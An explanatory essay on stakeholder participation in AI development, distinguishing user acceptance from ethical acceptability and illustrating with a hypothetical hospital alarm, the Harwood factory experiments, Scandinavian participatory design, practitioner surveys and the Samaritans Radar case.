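# Stakeholder participation in responsible AI development, and the limits of user acceptance as a goal

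## What participation, acceptance and learning from users mean

Stakeholder participation in AI development means involving people outside the development team in decisions about an AI system, both those who will use it and those affected by its use. It is part of responsible AI, the effort to develop and use AI so that it is safe, fair and accountable to the people it affects. Developers involve stakeholders for different reasons, and those reasons affect what they ask and how they respond to answers they dislike.

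In a hypothetical case, a hospital is considering an AI system that monitors patients and sounds an alarm when it predicts that one is about to get worse. The project team asks the nurses on two wards, "Would you use it?" Most say yes, because the present alarms go off all night and they would welcome a quieter system. A month later, someone asks the same nurses, "When would it mislead you?" They describe the night shift, when one nurse covers twenty beds and would take silence to mean that all is well. One nurse points out that patients on a certain heart drug never develop the fast pulse the system looks for. None of the nurses has changed their mind about using the system, but the hospital has now learned how it could fail, whereas the first question showed only that most nurses would accept it.

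The nurses here are users because they operate the system or act on its output. The patients are affected non-users, people whom a system affects but who do not operate it. So are pedestrians near a self-driving car and welfare applicants whose applications are screened by software. "Stakeholder" covers both groups and anyone else with an interest in the system, including the hospital's managers and the alarm's vendor. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, hold that people who use AI or "live with its consequences" should have a say in it. That group is somewhat smaller, since stakeholders also include the vendor, which already has plenty of influence.

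The alarm is also safety-relevant AI, meaning AI whose errors or misuse can cause serious harm to people. Examples include AI used in medicine, transport, welfare decisions and advice to people in crisis. If a team building a music recommender asks only whether people would use it, the worst result is probably poor recommendations, but if a hospital asks only this about the alarm, a patient on the heart drug may die.

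Participation here means involvement that lets stakeholders influence decisions about a system. Answering "Would you use it?" counts as participation only if a no could have changed something. Learning from users means seeking information from them that could show the design to be wrong, and changing the design when it does. For example, if a nurse's remark about a heart drug reveals a flaw in an alarm's design, a team that records the remark but installs the alarm unchanged has not learned from the nurse.

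### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance is people's willingness to use a system or put up with it, and surveys, ratings or usage figures can measure it. Acceptability is whether the system deserves that acceptance, given its risks and benefits and who they fall on. Because acceptability is a judgement about the system rather than a fact about people, even universal acceptance would not establish it.

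The philosopher of technology Behnam Taebi makes a similar distinction in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2016). He defines social acceptance as the fact that a community accepts "or merely tolerates" a new technology, and ethical acceptability as a reflection on the technology that takes in the moral issues it raises. Since toleration counts as acceptance under this definition, a nurse who uses the alarm because ward rules require her to will appear in the usage log as having accepted it. *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability* (Moesker, Pesch and Doorn, 2024) reviews how energy researchers use the two words and relays warnings from that field that acceptance is not the same as support and that people get used to many unwanted things once these are in place.

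A technology can be accepted without being acceptable. In Taebi's example, a company asked local communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did, so they had nominally volunteered. But the company had not told them that the plant would enrich uranium, which brings radiological risks, and had given them no quantitative estimate of the danger. It also consulted people who lived farther away and left out the opinions of those living right next to the proposed sites.

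Acceptance can mislead even when nobody hides anything. Taebi considers a poor country that willingly takes a richer country's nuclear waste because it needs the money, and points out that the compensation may become a bribe. He also notes that some of the people at risk have not been born yet, so nobody can ask them. His cases don't involve AI, but the same problem can arise there. Doctors may be happy with a triage program that shortens their day while their patients are harmed by the diagnoses it misses, and the doctors' consent is not a substitute for the patients'.

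Users also sometimes reject a system that works well. Suppose the hospital fixes the problem with the heart drug and tests the alarm for a year. The alarm detects deterioration earlier for every group of patients, with few false alerts. The nurses switch it off anyway, because the last product from the same vendor went off every ten minutes. Their decision is reasonable given what they know, even though the alarm is good. Scheer and Sonnberger argue that people who reject a technology are often rejecting the companies and institutions responsible for it, as the nurses are in this example.

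Clear real examples of technology that is acceptable but not accepted are surprisingly hard to find. Wind parks are a doubtful case. Communities near a site sometimes oppose them while the wider public approves, but those communities carry the burden and the region gets the electricity, so they may be right that the arrangement is unfair. Taebi thinks people sometimes refuse a technology because of an ethical problem that the decision makers overlooked. Refusal therefore seems to be evidence, but not proof, that a technology is unacceptable.

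To bring the two together, Taebi, building on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, borrows John Rawls's method of wide reflective equilibrium. This means moving back and forth between moral theories, general principles and people's considered judgements about particular cases, revising whatever fits worst until all three cohere. In the hospital, a nurse's judgement might be that one missed emergency is worse than fifty false alarms. A principle might be that no group of patients should end up less safe than before, and some theory of justice would support it. If the nurses favour a setting that leaves the heart patients worse off, either their judgement or the principle has to change.

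Taebi and van de Poel define acceptance and acceptability differently. Van de Poel treats acceptance as an equilibrium in which people fit their principles to judgements they take as given, while acceptability requires them to scrutinise those judgements too. Taebi places acceptance at the level of particular judgements and acceptability at the level of theory. The difference matters little to someone running a consultation, because both accounts treat a survey result as a starting point that reflection may overturn. Taebi concedes that the method may not produce agreement and still needs empirical testing.

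*Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, a study of three projects that introduced reused drinking water, concluded that even an ideal participation strategy was not enough to ensure ethical acceptability.

The term "acceptability" can be misleading. Moesker and colleagues found that innovation researchers, whose survey models aim to explain why people adopt a product, often use it to mean a person's willingness to use something they have not yet tried. An "acceptability study" of the hospital alarm could therefore include nothing about whether the alarm should be used on the ward.

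### Three aims, and what each does with an objector

A developer may involve people to gain their acceptance, to learn from them, or to share decisions with them. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, cite a 1977 work by Bjørn-Andersen and Hedberg that gave three similar reasons for involving users in the design of computer systems: to improve the knowledge on which designers build, to give people realistic expectations and reduce their resistance to change, and to increase democracy at work. A single project can have all three aims, but they call for different responses when somebody objects.

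So let a nurse stand up in a workshop and say that she does not want the alarm on her ward.

If the team's goal is acceptance, it will treat the nurse's objection to the alarm as an obstacle and respond by explaining the system again, offering training, or finding a respected colleague to vouch for it. Taebi quotes a proposal to use "marketing methods" to give new technologies the best chance of a successful introduction, and objects that this replaces the question of why people reject a technology with the question of how to get them to accept it. Seeking acceptance can still be worthwhile. The nurse may wrongly believe that the alarm records her conversations, in which case correcting her would help her, and even a good alarm protects no one if nobody switches it on. But her objection may also be correct, and a team whose only goal is acceptance has no reason to find out whether it is.

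If the team wants to learn, it asks her what she has seen, then treats her objection as a hypothesis about the alarm and tests it. If she is right, the team changes the design, and if not, it can go ahead without her agreement. This takes her seriously, but only as a source of information. An objection such as "I don't want a machine deciding when I look at a patient" makes sense but contains nothing to test, so a team looking only for faults may well not know what to do with it.

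If the team has agreed to share the decision, someone who objects does not have to prove anything. Bjerknes and Bratteteig describe democratic ideals as including the right to disagree with those in power and to build up one's own knowledge in support of that view. Her objection goes into a negotiation or a vote, and it can stop the project. This does not give every individual a veto. Taebi cites Hansson's observation that informed consent gives a single patient a veto, but that no engineering project could give one to everyone it affects.

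Sharing a decision does not make it a good one, either. The nurses could vote for the alarm by a large majority even if it had the heart-drug problem, so a team that shares its decisions still has to look for faults.

### Pateman's three kinds of participation

The political theorist Carole Pateman found a similar confusion in 1960s writing about factories and offices. Management writers used "participation" for almost anything, from letting a worker question a decision to letting a group solve a problem by itself. In her Oxford thesis, *Participation and Recent Theories of Democracy*, Pateman (1970) sorted these cases by who held the final power to decide.

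In pseudo-participation, management has already decided and uses discussion to get employees to accept the decision. In partial participation, two or more parties influence each other, but one keeps the final say. In full participation, every member of the deciding body has equal power over the outcome. Pateman's examples of full participation were groups of British miners and car workers who organised their own daily work with almost no supervision. She insisted on the difference between influence and power, because a person can affect a decision and still be a permanent subordinate of those who make it.

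Pateman's account of the Glacier Metal Company shows how hard it can be to judge workers' power from a company's formal rules. Glacier employed about 3,000 people. Its works councils included managers, staff and shop stewards, and its constitution required unanimous agreement for any change of policy. In practice, the board kept control of investment, dividends and senior appointments, and the councils mostly discussed matters closer to the shop floor. One published account from Glacier reported that its managers could make far more changes without objections than managers elsewhere. Pateman concluded that the system's main effect had probably been to legitimise the management's power.

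Pateman also found that even very small amounts of participation have a psychological effect, and that pseudo-participation also seems to help people's confidence. This is a problem for anyone who judges a workshop by its feedback forms, because participants may leave feeling heard after an exercise that could not have changed anything. Pateman admits that, although the distinction between pseudo and partial participation is clear in theory, it may be hard to tell which took place in a particular case.

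Her three kinds of participation do not match the three aims exactly. Seeking acceptance alone tends towards pseudo-participation. Learning from users is compatible with partial participation, because users can correct the developer even if the developer makes the final decision. Sharing decisions means the developer gives up some of that authority. Palacin, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *The Design of Pseudo-Participation*, apply the term to digital public services and add the issue of who controls the agenda, since people may lack a say in what is discussed as well as in what is decided. For example, nurses may be allowed to choose the alarm's tone but not whether to have an alarm.

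Almost half a century later, Pateman still held the core of the argument, but acknowledged that most of the factories she had described were gone. "Better talk is good," she said in a conversation published in *Reflecting on Fifty Years of Democratic Theory* (Pateman and Smith, 2019), but she doubted how much it could achieve if institutions stayed the same.

### Where participatory design came from

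Scandinavian trade unions were meanwhile trying to change the institutions. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to examine computers from the workers' point of view, and a research project followed from 1971 to 1973. Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975) describe it in *The Trade Unions* as the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without the employers. It produced textbooks, training courses and agreements on technology. Sweden's DEMOS project (1975–79) and Denmark's DUE (1977–80) continued the work. All three projects aimed to strengthen the unions, on the assumption that workers and owners have opposing interests that good design cannot reconcile.

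A 1976 Swedish law gave unions the right to influence changes in working conditions. Göransdotter (2024), a design historian, explains that managers, unions and computer developers therefore had to negotiate over how new systems should work.

The best-known project, UTOPIA, began in 1981 on the initiative of the Nordic graphic workers' unions. Newspapers were about to move page layout onto computers, and the unions wanted tools for skilled workers instead of tools that would replace them. The researchers started with formal system descriptions, but these were too abstract for the printers to work with. From 1982 they built mock-ups, using a cardboard box as the laser printer and projected slides as the screen. The workers could then show how they would lay out a page without first having to describe their skill in words. A parallel project called Florence (1984–87) built systems with hospital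 nurses, who kept using the pilot version after the research ended.

The printers had at best partial success at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, UTOPIA's pilot site. Kraft and Bansler (1992) report in *The Collective Resource Approach* that the newspaper bought the technology, but its management refused the new organisation of work designed to go with it, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. They conclude that the collective resource approach as a whole had no major effect on daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces.

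Bjerknes and Bratteteig give a reason to hesitate before calling this the missing example of something acceptable that people would not accept. The new technology also threatened the jobs of the newspapers' typists, mostly women, who keyed in the journalists' copy. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little trace of the typists' interests in the work agreements that UTOPIA approved, and they argue that the project supported the graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men. Göransdotter likewise finds that the union's strategy in effect shut unskilled workers out of the trade. The printers had real influence over a design that also affected people who had almost none.

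Both of these older papers complain that by the early 1990s researchers in the tradition had turned from power at work to making the design process more cooperative. The purpose of participation was still unsettled when the idea reached AI. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds enormous variation in methods, theories and even goals, and *Power to the People?* (2022) reports a lack of clarity about what meaningful participation involves, along with a risk of co-optation. Maas and Moreno Inglés, in *Beyond Participatory AI*, argue that giving stakeholders real power takes legal, economic and political arrangements that the field has not analysed in enough depth. The Swedish printers had a statute that obliged their employers to negotiate, whereas a nurse invited to a developer's workshop may have only as much say as the developer chooses to give her.

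## Deciding what the participation is for

If participants have only as much say as the developer gives them, the developer needs to decide how much to give, and why, before inviting anyone. Most other choices depend on that decision. A hospital that wants its nurses to use a new alarm will invite nurses, probably once it has something to show them. If it wants to know when the alarm fails, it also needs to invite patients and their relatives while the vendor can still change the software. If it wants to share the decision about whether to buy the alarm, it has to involve people before it signs the contract.

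Partnership on AI's *Stakeholder Engagement in the Context of AI*, a draft guide from a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, lists companies' incentives for involving people, which include reducing harm and improving the product, but also avoiding bad publicity and increasing AI adoption. A company could run the same focus group for any of these reasons. The guide does not rank them, and advises companies to identify their purpose first and then pick a method that suits it.

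A team that doesn't decide beforehand what participation is for can choose a purpose later to fit the results. Suppose twelve nurses attend a workshop about a patient alarm. Nine like it, and the other three each describe a night when it would have missed a patient. One manager could truthfully report 75% approval and another three possible faults. If nobody wrote down the workshop's purpose beforehand, the hospital's board will probably hear about the approval rate rather than the faults.

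### The case for acceptance

There is a good argument for making acceptance a goal for safety systems, although writers on participation tend to be suspicious of it. A lane-keeping system does nothing for a driver who has switched it off because it beeps on every narrow road. Acceptance can also change which of two designs is safer. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of emergencies but annoys nurses so much that they leave it on in only half the rooms. If emergencies happen equally often in every room, it catches 45% of them. A cruder alarm that detects 60% and stays on everywhere catches more, so a team that compared only the detection rates would buy the less safe alarm.

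Developers can want users to accept a system for reasons other than sales. When nurses reject a good alarm, it mostly hurts patients, who had no part in rejecting it. A government faces the same problem on a larger scale if it builds a useful service that people distrust too much to use.

The classic evidence that participation can win acceptance comes from a pyjama factory. *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (Coch and French, 1948) describes an experiment at the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation in Marion, Virginia. Lester Coch was Harwood's personnel manager, and John French was a psychologist advising the company. When Harwood moved workers to new tasks, output fell and many of them quit.

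In 1947 managers changed the jobs of four groups of workers and set new piece rates (pay per item). *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) describes how each group learned of the changes. Managers called a control group of 18 pressers into the office, told them that competition made the change necessary, and took questions. A group of 13 pyjama folders nominated representatives, who helped design the new job and set the rate. In two smaller groups, of eight and seven workers, everyone took part.

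Three of the 18 pressers (17%) quit within 40 days, and the group filed grievances and held back its output. Output fell by about a third and did not recover for 30 days, according to a blog retelling, Learn2Reinvent's *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019). *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* (Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen, 2017) quotes French's figure that workers with full participation ended up producing about 15% more than before the change. Coch and French later reunited 13 of the pressers for another new job, this time with full participation, and the group quickly reached the expected efficiency.

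That second trial matters because the pressers were an odd choice of control group. The psychologist Kurt Lewin, who oversaw the factory's research, had already described them as a close-knit group that held its output to 50 units a day and turned on a member who produced more. Some of the difference between them and the folders may therefore have had nothing to do with participation. The second trial compares the pressers with themselves, but by then managers had dispersed the group around the factory, which may also have weakened their resistance.

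Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen point out that the workers influenced the methods, but management had already set the goal. The participating groups also heard a more vivid explanation than the pressers did. Coch and French asked them to compare two garments, and said that the one from 1946 had sold for twice as much as the one from 1947. Desmond and Wilson find no matching general fall in prices, and note that consumer prices rose 17% between June 1946 and March 1947. The workers had recently chosen a union to negotiate their piece rates, and a union official might have questioned the story. But William Gomberg, who headed the union's engineering section, later said that the union had not known about the experiment. The experiment's defenders disputed his claim.

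French and others repeated the experiment at other Harwood plants and, in a study published in 1960, in Norway. This time the unions knew about it. Desmond and Wilson report that these studies did less to confirm the original hypotheses, and suggest that this may be why the studies received much less attention.

A later factory experiment gives firmer support. Das and Shikdar (1999), in *Participative Versus Assigned Production Standard Setting in a Repetitive Industrial Task*, randomly divided 32 workers at a fish-processing plant into four groups. Workers who set their own targets trimmed 46% more fish than those with no target, while workers assigned a hard target trimmed 23% more. The workers without a target also received no feedback, so the 46% does not measure the effect of participation alone. The fairer comparison is with the hard-target group. Workers who set their own targets trimmed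 about 19% more fish than that group, even though they chose lower targets. In an earlier laboratory study by the same researchers, however, university students did better with the hard target.

This makes it plausible that people often work harder at a change they helped plan, and having a say may raise acceptance regardless of what they ask for. But neither experiment tested whether the change was good for the workers. At Harwood, the same technique might have worked just as well for an unfair piece rate. Acceptance is therefore a reasonable purpose once a team has separate evidence that its system deserves to be accepted, but without it the team may only be making a bad system harder to refuse.

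### The case for learning

Users know about conditions that developers don't think to test. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, cite research by Zając and colleagues, which found that most of the problems clinics had in introducing machine learning systems came from a poor fit with clinicians' needs and existing routines. Testing a system's accuracy on stored patient records would miss many of these problems.

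People who never use a system can know such things too. A welfare applicant with two casual jobs may know that one employer always reports her wages a month late. A program that compares her declared income with payroll records would flag her as a possible fraud every month, and the caseworkers who use the program might never find out why.

When the purpose of participation is to learn about a system's faults, one nurse's knowledge of a heart drug is enough to reveal a problem with an alarm if patient records support what she says, regardless of how many of her colleagues like the alarm. But a lack of reported faults is weak evidence that there are none. If nobody mentions a fault in ten workshops, it may only be because the person who knew about it was on shift.

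The team also has to ask about more than the product's features. Partnership on AI gives the example of a company developing a chatbot. In user testing, the company might ask which persona people prefer, while in broader engagement it would consider what happens when users come to depend on a persona for wellness advice. People may come to depend on the persona they like best, so a company that asked only about preferences could choose the more harmful persona.

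Maas and Moreno Inglés call participation instrumental when its goal is a better-functioning system, and they consider that goal justified. They also relay a warning that companies can use what communities tell them to increase profits while the communities gain little.

### The case for sharing the decision, and the case against

Some questions about a system have no technical answer. If a more sensitive alarm would catch one more emergency a year but wake every patient on the ward twice a night, somebody has to decide whether that is worth it. The vendor knows more about the software than the patients do, but that does not make it a better judge of how they should live with the risk. Maas and Moreno Inglés describe participation as having intrinsic value here, because people should have a say in AI systems that affect their lives, even if their involvement does not improve the product.

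The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks many calls for participation go too far. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he argues against involving a wider public in more decisions about AI at every stage, from design to deployment. He does not object to democratic control itself, and favours a deliberative approach to governing AI.

Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise an argument by Himmelreich that participation takes money and time and may lead to worse-informed decisions, so anyone who demands it has to justify it. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a system of cooperation could justify it, but Himmelreich argues that AI does not meet these conditions. Software in a court may serve a coercive institution, but the court was coercive before it had the software. Where AI seems to have pervasive effects, he attributes them to underlying social structures.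 He also thinks that democracy is "not well-equipped to afford a proper response to problems of injustice".

Maas and Moreno Inglés accept much of this. They agree that participation is expensive and that not everyone should take part, and they would involve representative groups instead. But they reject two of his premises. On coercion, they reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts have built it into their work. People have to live under these systems even if no single one forces anyone to do anything. On pervasive effects, they argue that nobody can separate software from the society around it. For example, when developers define what counts as a "fair" system, they affect how it treats particular groups.

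Their reply on coercion is little help to someone deciding about one system. They concede that a single application may create no new coercion, and in their broader sense of the word, electricity and bank accounts are coercive too. The point about fairness is stronger because it applies to individual systems. Someone has to choose how a program's errors fall on different groups, and technical skill gives the developer no special right to make that choice.

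Himmelreich's conditions are still useful for deciding where to spend a limited budget. Welfare offices and courts already have power over people who cannot go elsewhere, so the case for sharing decisions about their software is much stronger than for a music recommender. Himmelreich could answer that elected governments already give the public a say over welfare offices, but that answer seems weaker where officials buy a system without public debate. Either way, his point about cost is a reason to share a few important decisions with people who have time to study them, rather than consult everybody about everything.

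In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, and observe that people still disagree about what democratizing AI means.

### What practitioners report

Kallina and colleagues compared the reasons organisations give for involving stakeholders with those of people who build AI. They first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations: eleven multi-stakeholder bodies, eight intergovernmental bodies, six governmental bodies and four civil society groups. They left out guidance by companies because they wanted to compare the recommendations with what companies do. They found five expected benefits in the documents, and later estimated how much current industry practice contributes to each.

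| Expected benefit | Organisations, out of 29 | Contribution of current practice, as Kallina and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting decision power towards affected people | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which the system will work | 26 | Medium, with limited scope |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, with limited scope |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
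| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, with limited scope |

Trust is the benefit closest to acceptance, and fewer organisations mention it than mention power, context or risk. Even the organisations that mention trust hope, in part, that people who understand a system will trust it only as far as they should.

The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, asking most questions about one system that each had worked on. Respondents could pick several reasons for involving stakeholders. The most common were understanding stakeholders' needs (58%) and concerns (52%), followed by usability (48%) and a better fit with customers' expectations (41%). Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 11% wanted to give agency to the people affected by the system. The 28% who cited meeting legal requirements ranked it, on average, as their second most important reason.

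Kallina and colleagues conclude that commercial interests drive most involvement. The survey alone does not quite establish this, since a developer looking for safety problems would also tick "concerns". The interviews with ten respondents support it better. Nine described involvement as a way to meet clients' needs or to find a market. One said his management cared only about whether customers would buy the product.

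Among the respondents, 58% had involved typical end-users. Only 11% had involved affected non-users, although 32% said their system affected such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Kallina and colleagues found no significant sign that developers were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. This is weak evidence that expected effects make no difference, because the numbers are so small. The percentages imply that only three of the 37 respondents who expected an effect on the public had involved it, compared with two of the other 93.

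Involvement also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which developers usually run after the system's purpose is settled. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective with users or affected non-users. Three had involved outsiders to check whether an objective they had been given from above was worth pursuing.

Eight interviewees saw possible conflicts between what stakeholders might say and their organisations' commercial interests, and seven saw conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". He had also identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, and found that management cared only about the possible bad press.

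The sample limits how far these numbers generalise. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Prolific could not filter for AI practitioners directly, so the researchers used related skills and screening questions. Of all respondents, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe, and 37% lived in the UK. The interviewees were volunteers, and nine of the ten were men. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people interested in the subject. Kallina and colleagues infer that other practitioners may involve stakeholders even less. That is plausible, but 78% of the respondents had worked on AI for three years or less, and junior staff may not know whom their company consulted before they joined.

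### Writing the purpose down

A hospital might write that it will "engage nurses and patients to build trust in the alarm and make sure it meets their needs". No possible answer from a nurse or patient would conflict with that sentence, so it commits the hospital to nothing. A useful purpose statement names the decisions that are still open and the findings that would change or stop the project. For the alarm, it could read like this:

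> Before 1 March we will meet night nurses, former patients and relatives to find situations where the new alarm would stay silent while a patient gets worse. The vendor can still change the alert settings and the warning screen. We have not decided whether to install the alarm on the heart ward. We have decided to replace the present alarms on the other wards this year, and we will not reopen that decision unless the meetings reveal a danger to patients. The head of patient safety will check every reported problem against past records. If the new alarm would miss patients that the present alarms catch, we will not install it on the wards concerned until the vendor fixes the fault. If the vendor cannot fix it by June, we will cancel the order.

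The hospital compares the new system with its present alarms because every alarm misses some patients. If a single missed patient could stop the project, the hospital might keep a worse system. Promising only to "consider" reports of missed patients would let the hospital install the new system no matter what it heard.

This statement is about learning, so it does not address the objection of the nurse who does not want a machine deciding when she looks at a patient. If the hospital wants to share the decision about the heart ward, it should add who will decide, such as a panel of nurses and former patients, and say that the panel may refuse the alarm without proving it is faulty. If the hospital does not intend to give anyone that power, it should say so in the invitation.

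Someone who can cancel the order should sign the statement before the first meeting. Nearly half of the interviewees in the study by Kallina and colleagues said the hard part was getting their organisation to act on what stakeholders had told them. It is easier to hold a manager to a condition she agreed to before she knew the results, though her signature will not remove this difficulty.

Sometimes a team tries to write such a statement and finds that there is nothing left to decide, because the contract is final, the settings are fixed, and no finding would delay the launch. The team may still have good reason to meet the nurses, who need to know how the alarm works, but it should call the meeting a training session. A team with more than one purpose should look for faults before it seeks acceptance. Otherwise it may persuade the nurses to rely on the alarm before discovering that the alarm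 misses patients on the heart drug.

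## Choosing who takes part and what they can decide

Once a team has written down its purpose, it has to decide whom to consult. Future users are the obvious choice, because the team knows who they are and they often want the product. But they can be a tiny fraction of the people a system affects, as a British charity discovered in 2014.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans is a charity that runs a helpline for people in distress. On 29 October 2014 it launched Samaritans Radar, a free tool for users of Twitter (now X). When someone signed up, Radar scanned the posts of everyone they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "help me". If it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the post and advice on offering support. The charity hoped to catch calls for help that friends had missed.

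Subscribers chose to use Radar, but Samaritans acknowledges that nobody notified the people whose posts it scanned or asked for their consent. In its launch announcement, Samaritans (2014) promised privacy only to subscribers, whose alerts would go to their own email address and never to their Twitter followers.

People with mental health problems objected within days. Many used Twitter to talk to others in the same position, and some now felt they would have to censor themselves. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* quotes a former Samaritans volunteer who asked what would happen if one of your followers was your stalker. Radar would alert the stalker whenever you were most vulnerable, and the stalker would presumably have been satisfied with it. At first, only organisations could ask Samaritans to exclude their posts. The charity later let individuals do the same,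 but people could opt out only if they had heard of Radar.

Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014) says that by 2 November, 3,000 people had activated Radar and it was reportedly tracking more than 1.64 million accounts. The first figure is better supported, because Civil Society's *Samaritans takes legal advice over controversial Twitter monitoring app* attributes a similar number to the charity itself. The origin of the second is unclear, but it is plausible, at about 550 accounts per subscriber. If it is roughly right, a survey of every subscriber would have reached fewer than one in 500 of the people involved.

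Samaritans spent over a year developing Radar, took advice from academics and tested the tool with several groups of users. The UK's data protection regulator later looked into that testing, and its letter to the charity appears in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). The regulator noted that many people had tested Radar, but that most or all had some connection to the project and many were eager for it to succeed. It also cited press reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and probably broke data protection law, although no complaint indicated that anyone had suffered harm in the short time it ran.

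Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days and closed it permanently in March 2015. In its apology, the charity said it had learned to "consult even more widely". That lesson is only partly right, because a single person with a stalker could have pointed out a problem that another thousand willing subscribers would probably have missed. The objectors may not have spoken for most of the people Radar scanned, some of whom might have been glad of a friend's call, but their warning about stalkers did not depend on how many people shared it.

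### Listing the people a system affects

A team can find people it would otherwise miss by following one output of its system, such as an alert or a risk score, until somebody has dealt with the consequences. Four questions help at each step.

| Question | Hospital alarm | Samaritans Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the system or acts on its output? | Ward nurses, including agency nurses at night | Subscribers |
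| Whom does it judge? | Patients | Everyone the subscribers follow |
| Who is nearby? | Patients in the next bed, visitors, wards that lend a nurse when the alarm sounds | Members of online support groups that go quiet |
| Who repairs its errors? | Doctors on call, technicians, relatives who notice that something is wrong | The person who has to explain that she was quoting a song |

People who fix a product's errors are easy to forget because its design often leaves them out, but they may know more about its failures than anyone else. An adviser who helps welfare applicants appeal decisions sees the program's mistakes every week, while the office that runs the program may see only closed cases.

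The list will usually be too long, so the team has to rank it. For each group, it should write down the worst harm the system could plausibly cause, how likely that is, whether anyone could undo it and whether the people concerned could avoid the system. A small group that faces death or the loss of its income comes before a much larger one that faces irritation. Ranking by value to the business gives almost the reverse order. The hospital's purchasing manager would come first, and patients on the heart drug, who buy nothing from the vendor, would come last. Such commercial priorities may help explain why so few of the practitioners surveyed by Kallina and colleagues had involved affected non-users.

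The team makes a severity ranking before it has talked to anyone, so the ranking should be provisional. Samaritans, for example, might well have put the people it scanned near the bottom, since its website said that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". The team can ask each participant who else the system might hurt, and move a group up the list if the answers reveal a harm it had not considered.

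### Finding participants

Developers usually choose the participants themselves. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* reviewed 80 research projects that described their methods as participatory, and in 74 of them the project leaders picked who took part. One practitioner described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". Another admitted that their team had started with people who were easy to contact and left out the groups the project was meant to benefit.

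An open call for participants is inexpensive, but it attracts people with strong opinions and free time. This is a serious problem if the team wants to know how common an opinion is, or if the participants will make decisions for others. It matters little if the team is looking for faults, because a nurse who is furious about an alarm may have an excellent reason.

Organisers of citizens' assemblies use random selection because it brings in people who would never answer an open call. But it works badly when the harm falls on a small group. Amsterdam has about 930,000 residents, of whom around 35,000 receive welfare, so a random panel of 50 would include about two welfare recipients. A team can draw names from the list of recipients instead, though that list leaves out people whose applications the city wrongly refused.

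Representatives, such as a nurse elected by her colleagues, have time to learn the subject and can bargain for people who would not speak up alone. But they answer mainly to the people who chose them. In the UTOPIA project, for example, the printers' unions represented skilled men well but hardly represented the typists.

Existing organisations, such as patient groups and welfare charities, have often seen hundreds of cases and will still be around to raise complaints after the project ends. They are also convenient for the developer, which is a reason for caution. In 2022 Amsterdam's audit office found that the city strikingly often invited organisations to participate instead of residents (Wagemakers and Hielkema, 2022, *Rekenkamer kritisch*).

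A sensible mixture for the hospital would depend on what it wants participants to do. To find faults, it could ask a heart charity to put it in touch with former patients and invite any nurse with a complaint. For a panel with power over the heart ward, it would do better to draw former patients at random and let the nurses elect their own members, because people who disagree with a decision will want to know why these members got to make it.

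Organisers should pay participants for their time and cover their travel and childcare. A hospital that pays consultants for advice should also pay former patients for theirs. Without pay, the process favours retired people and those whose employers let them attend. The fee should not depend on what participants say or whether they stay to the end. Welfare recipients also need to know beforehand whether the fee counts as income, because failing to declare it could get them investigated by the system they came to discuss.

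Paying participants does not remove the burden of taking part. One practitioner interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* said that people who joined in every decision would no longer "have a life to live". This is a good reason not to ask participants about everything, but it does not justify asking them only about minor design details. A team with two hours of somebody's time should use them on the decision that could hurt that person most.

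### Stand-ins and simulated participants

Teams often ask others to represent the affected people when they cannot reach them or would rather not spend the time. The projects in the 2023 review used teachers to represent children and actors to play patients. One practitioner recruited colleagues with backgrounds similar to those of the intended users.

Sometimes a team has to rely on stand-ins. If a patient died after a missed alarm, her relatives may be the best witnesses available. But a stand-in has not lived the other person's experience. A nurse can describe how patients behave at night, but she may not know that one of them lies awake wondering whether the silent machine is working. A team that uses stand-ins should record which claims came from them, and check those claims with the people concerned when it can.

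Some projects train a model to vote on a person's behalf, because nobody has time to vote on a hundred decisions a day. The person compares pairs of options, and the model learns a pattern from the choices. In one project that allocated resources, however, participants' values changed while they were making the comparisons. Someone might begin by caring only about resources near home, and then start to wonder about poverty elsewhere. The researcher compared modelling such preferences to "trying to hit a moving target". A model trained on the first answers would have kept voting according to values the participant no longer held.

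Language models make the substitution even easier, because a developer can ask one to answer as a 70-year-old heart patient. They can imitate survey answers fairly well when they have enough information. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But the researchers had to interview all 1,052 people first, and a developer in a hurry wants to avoid that step.

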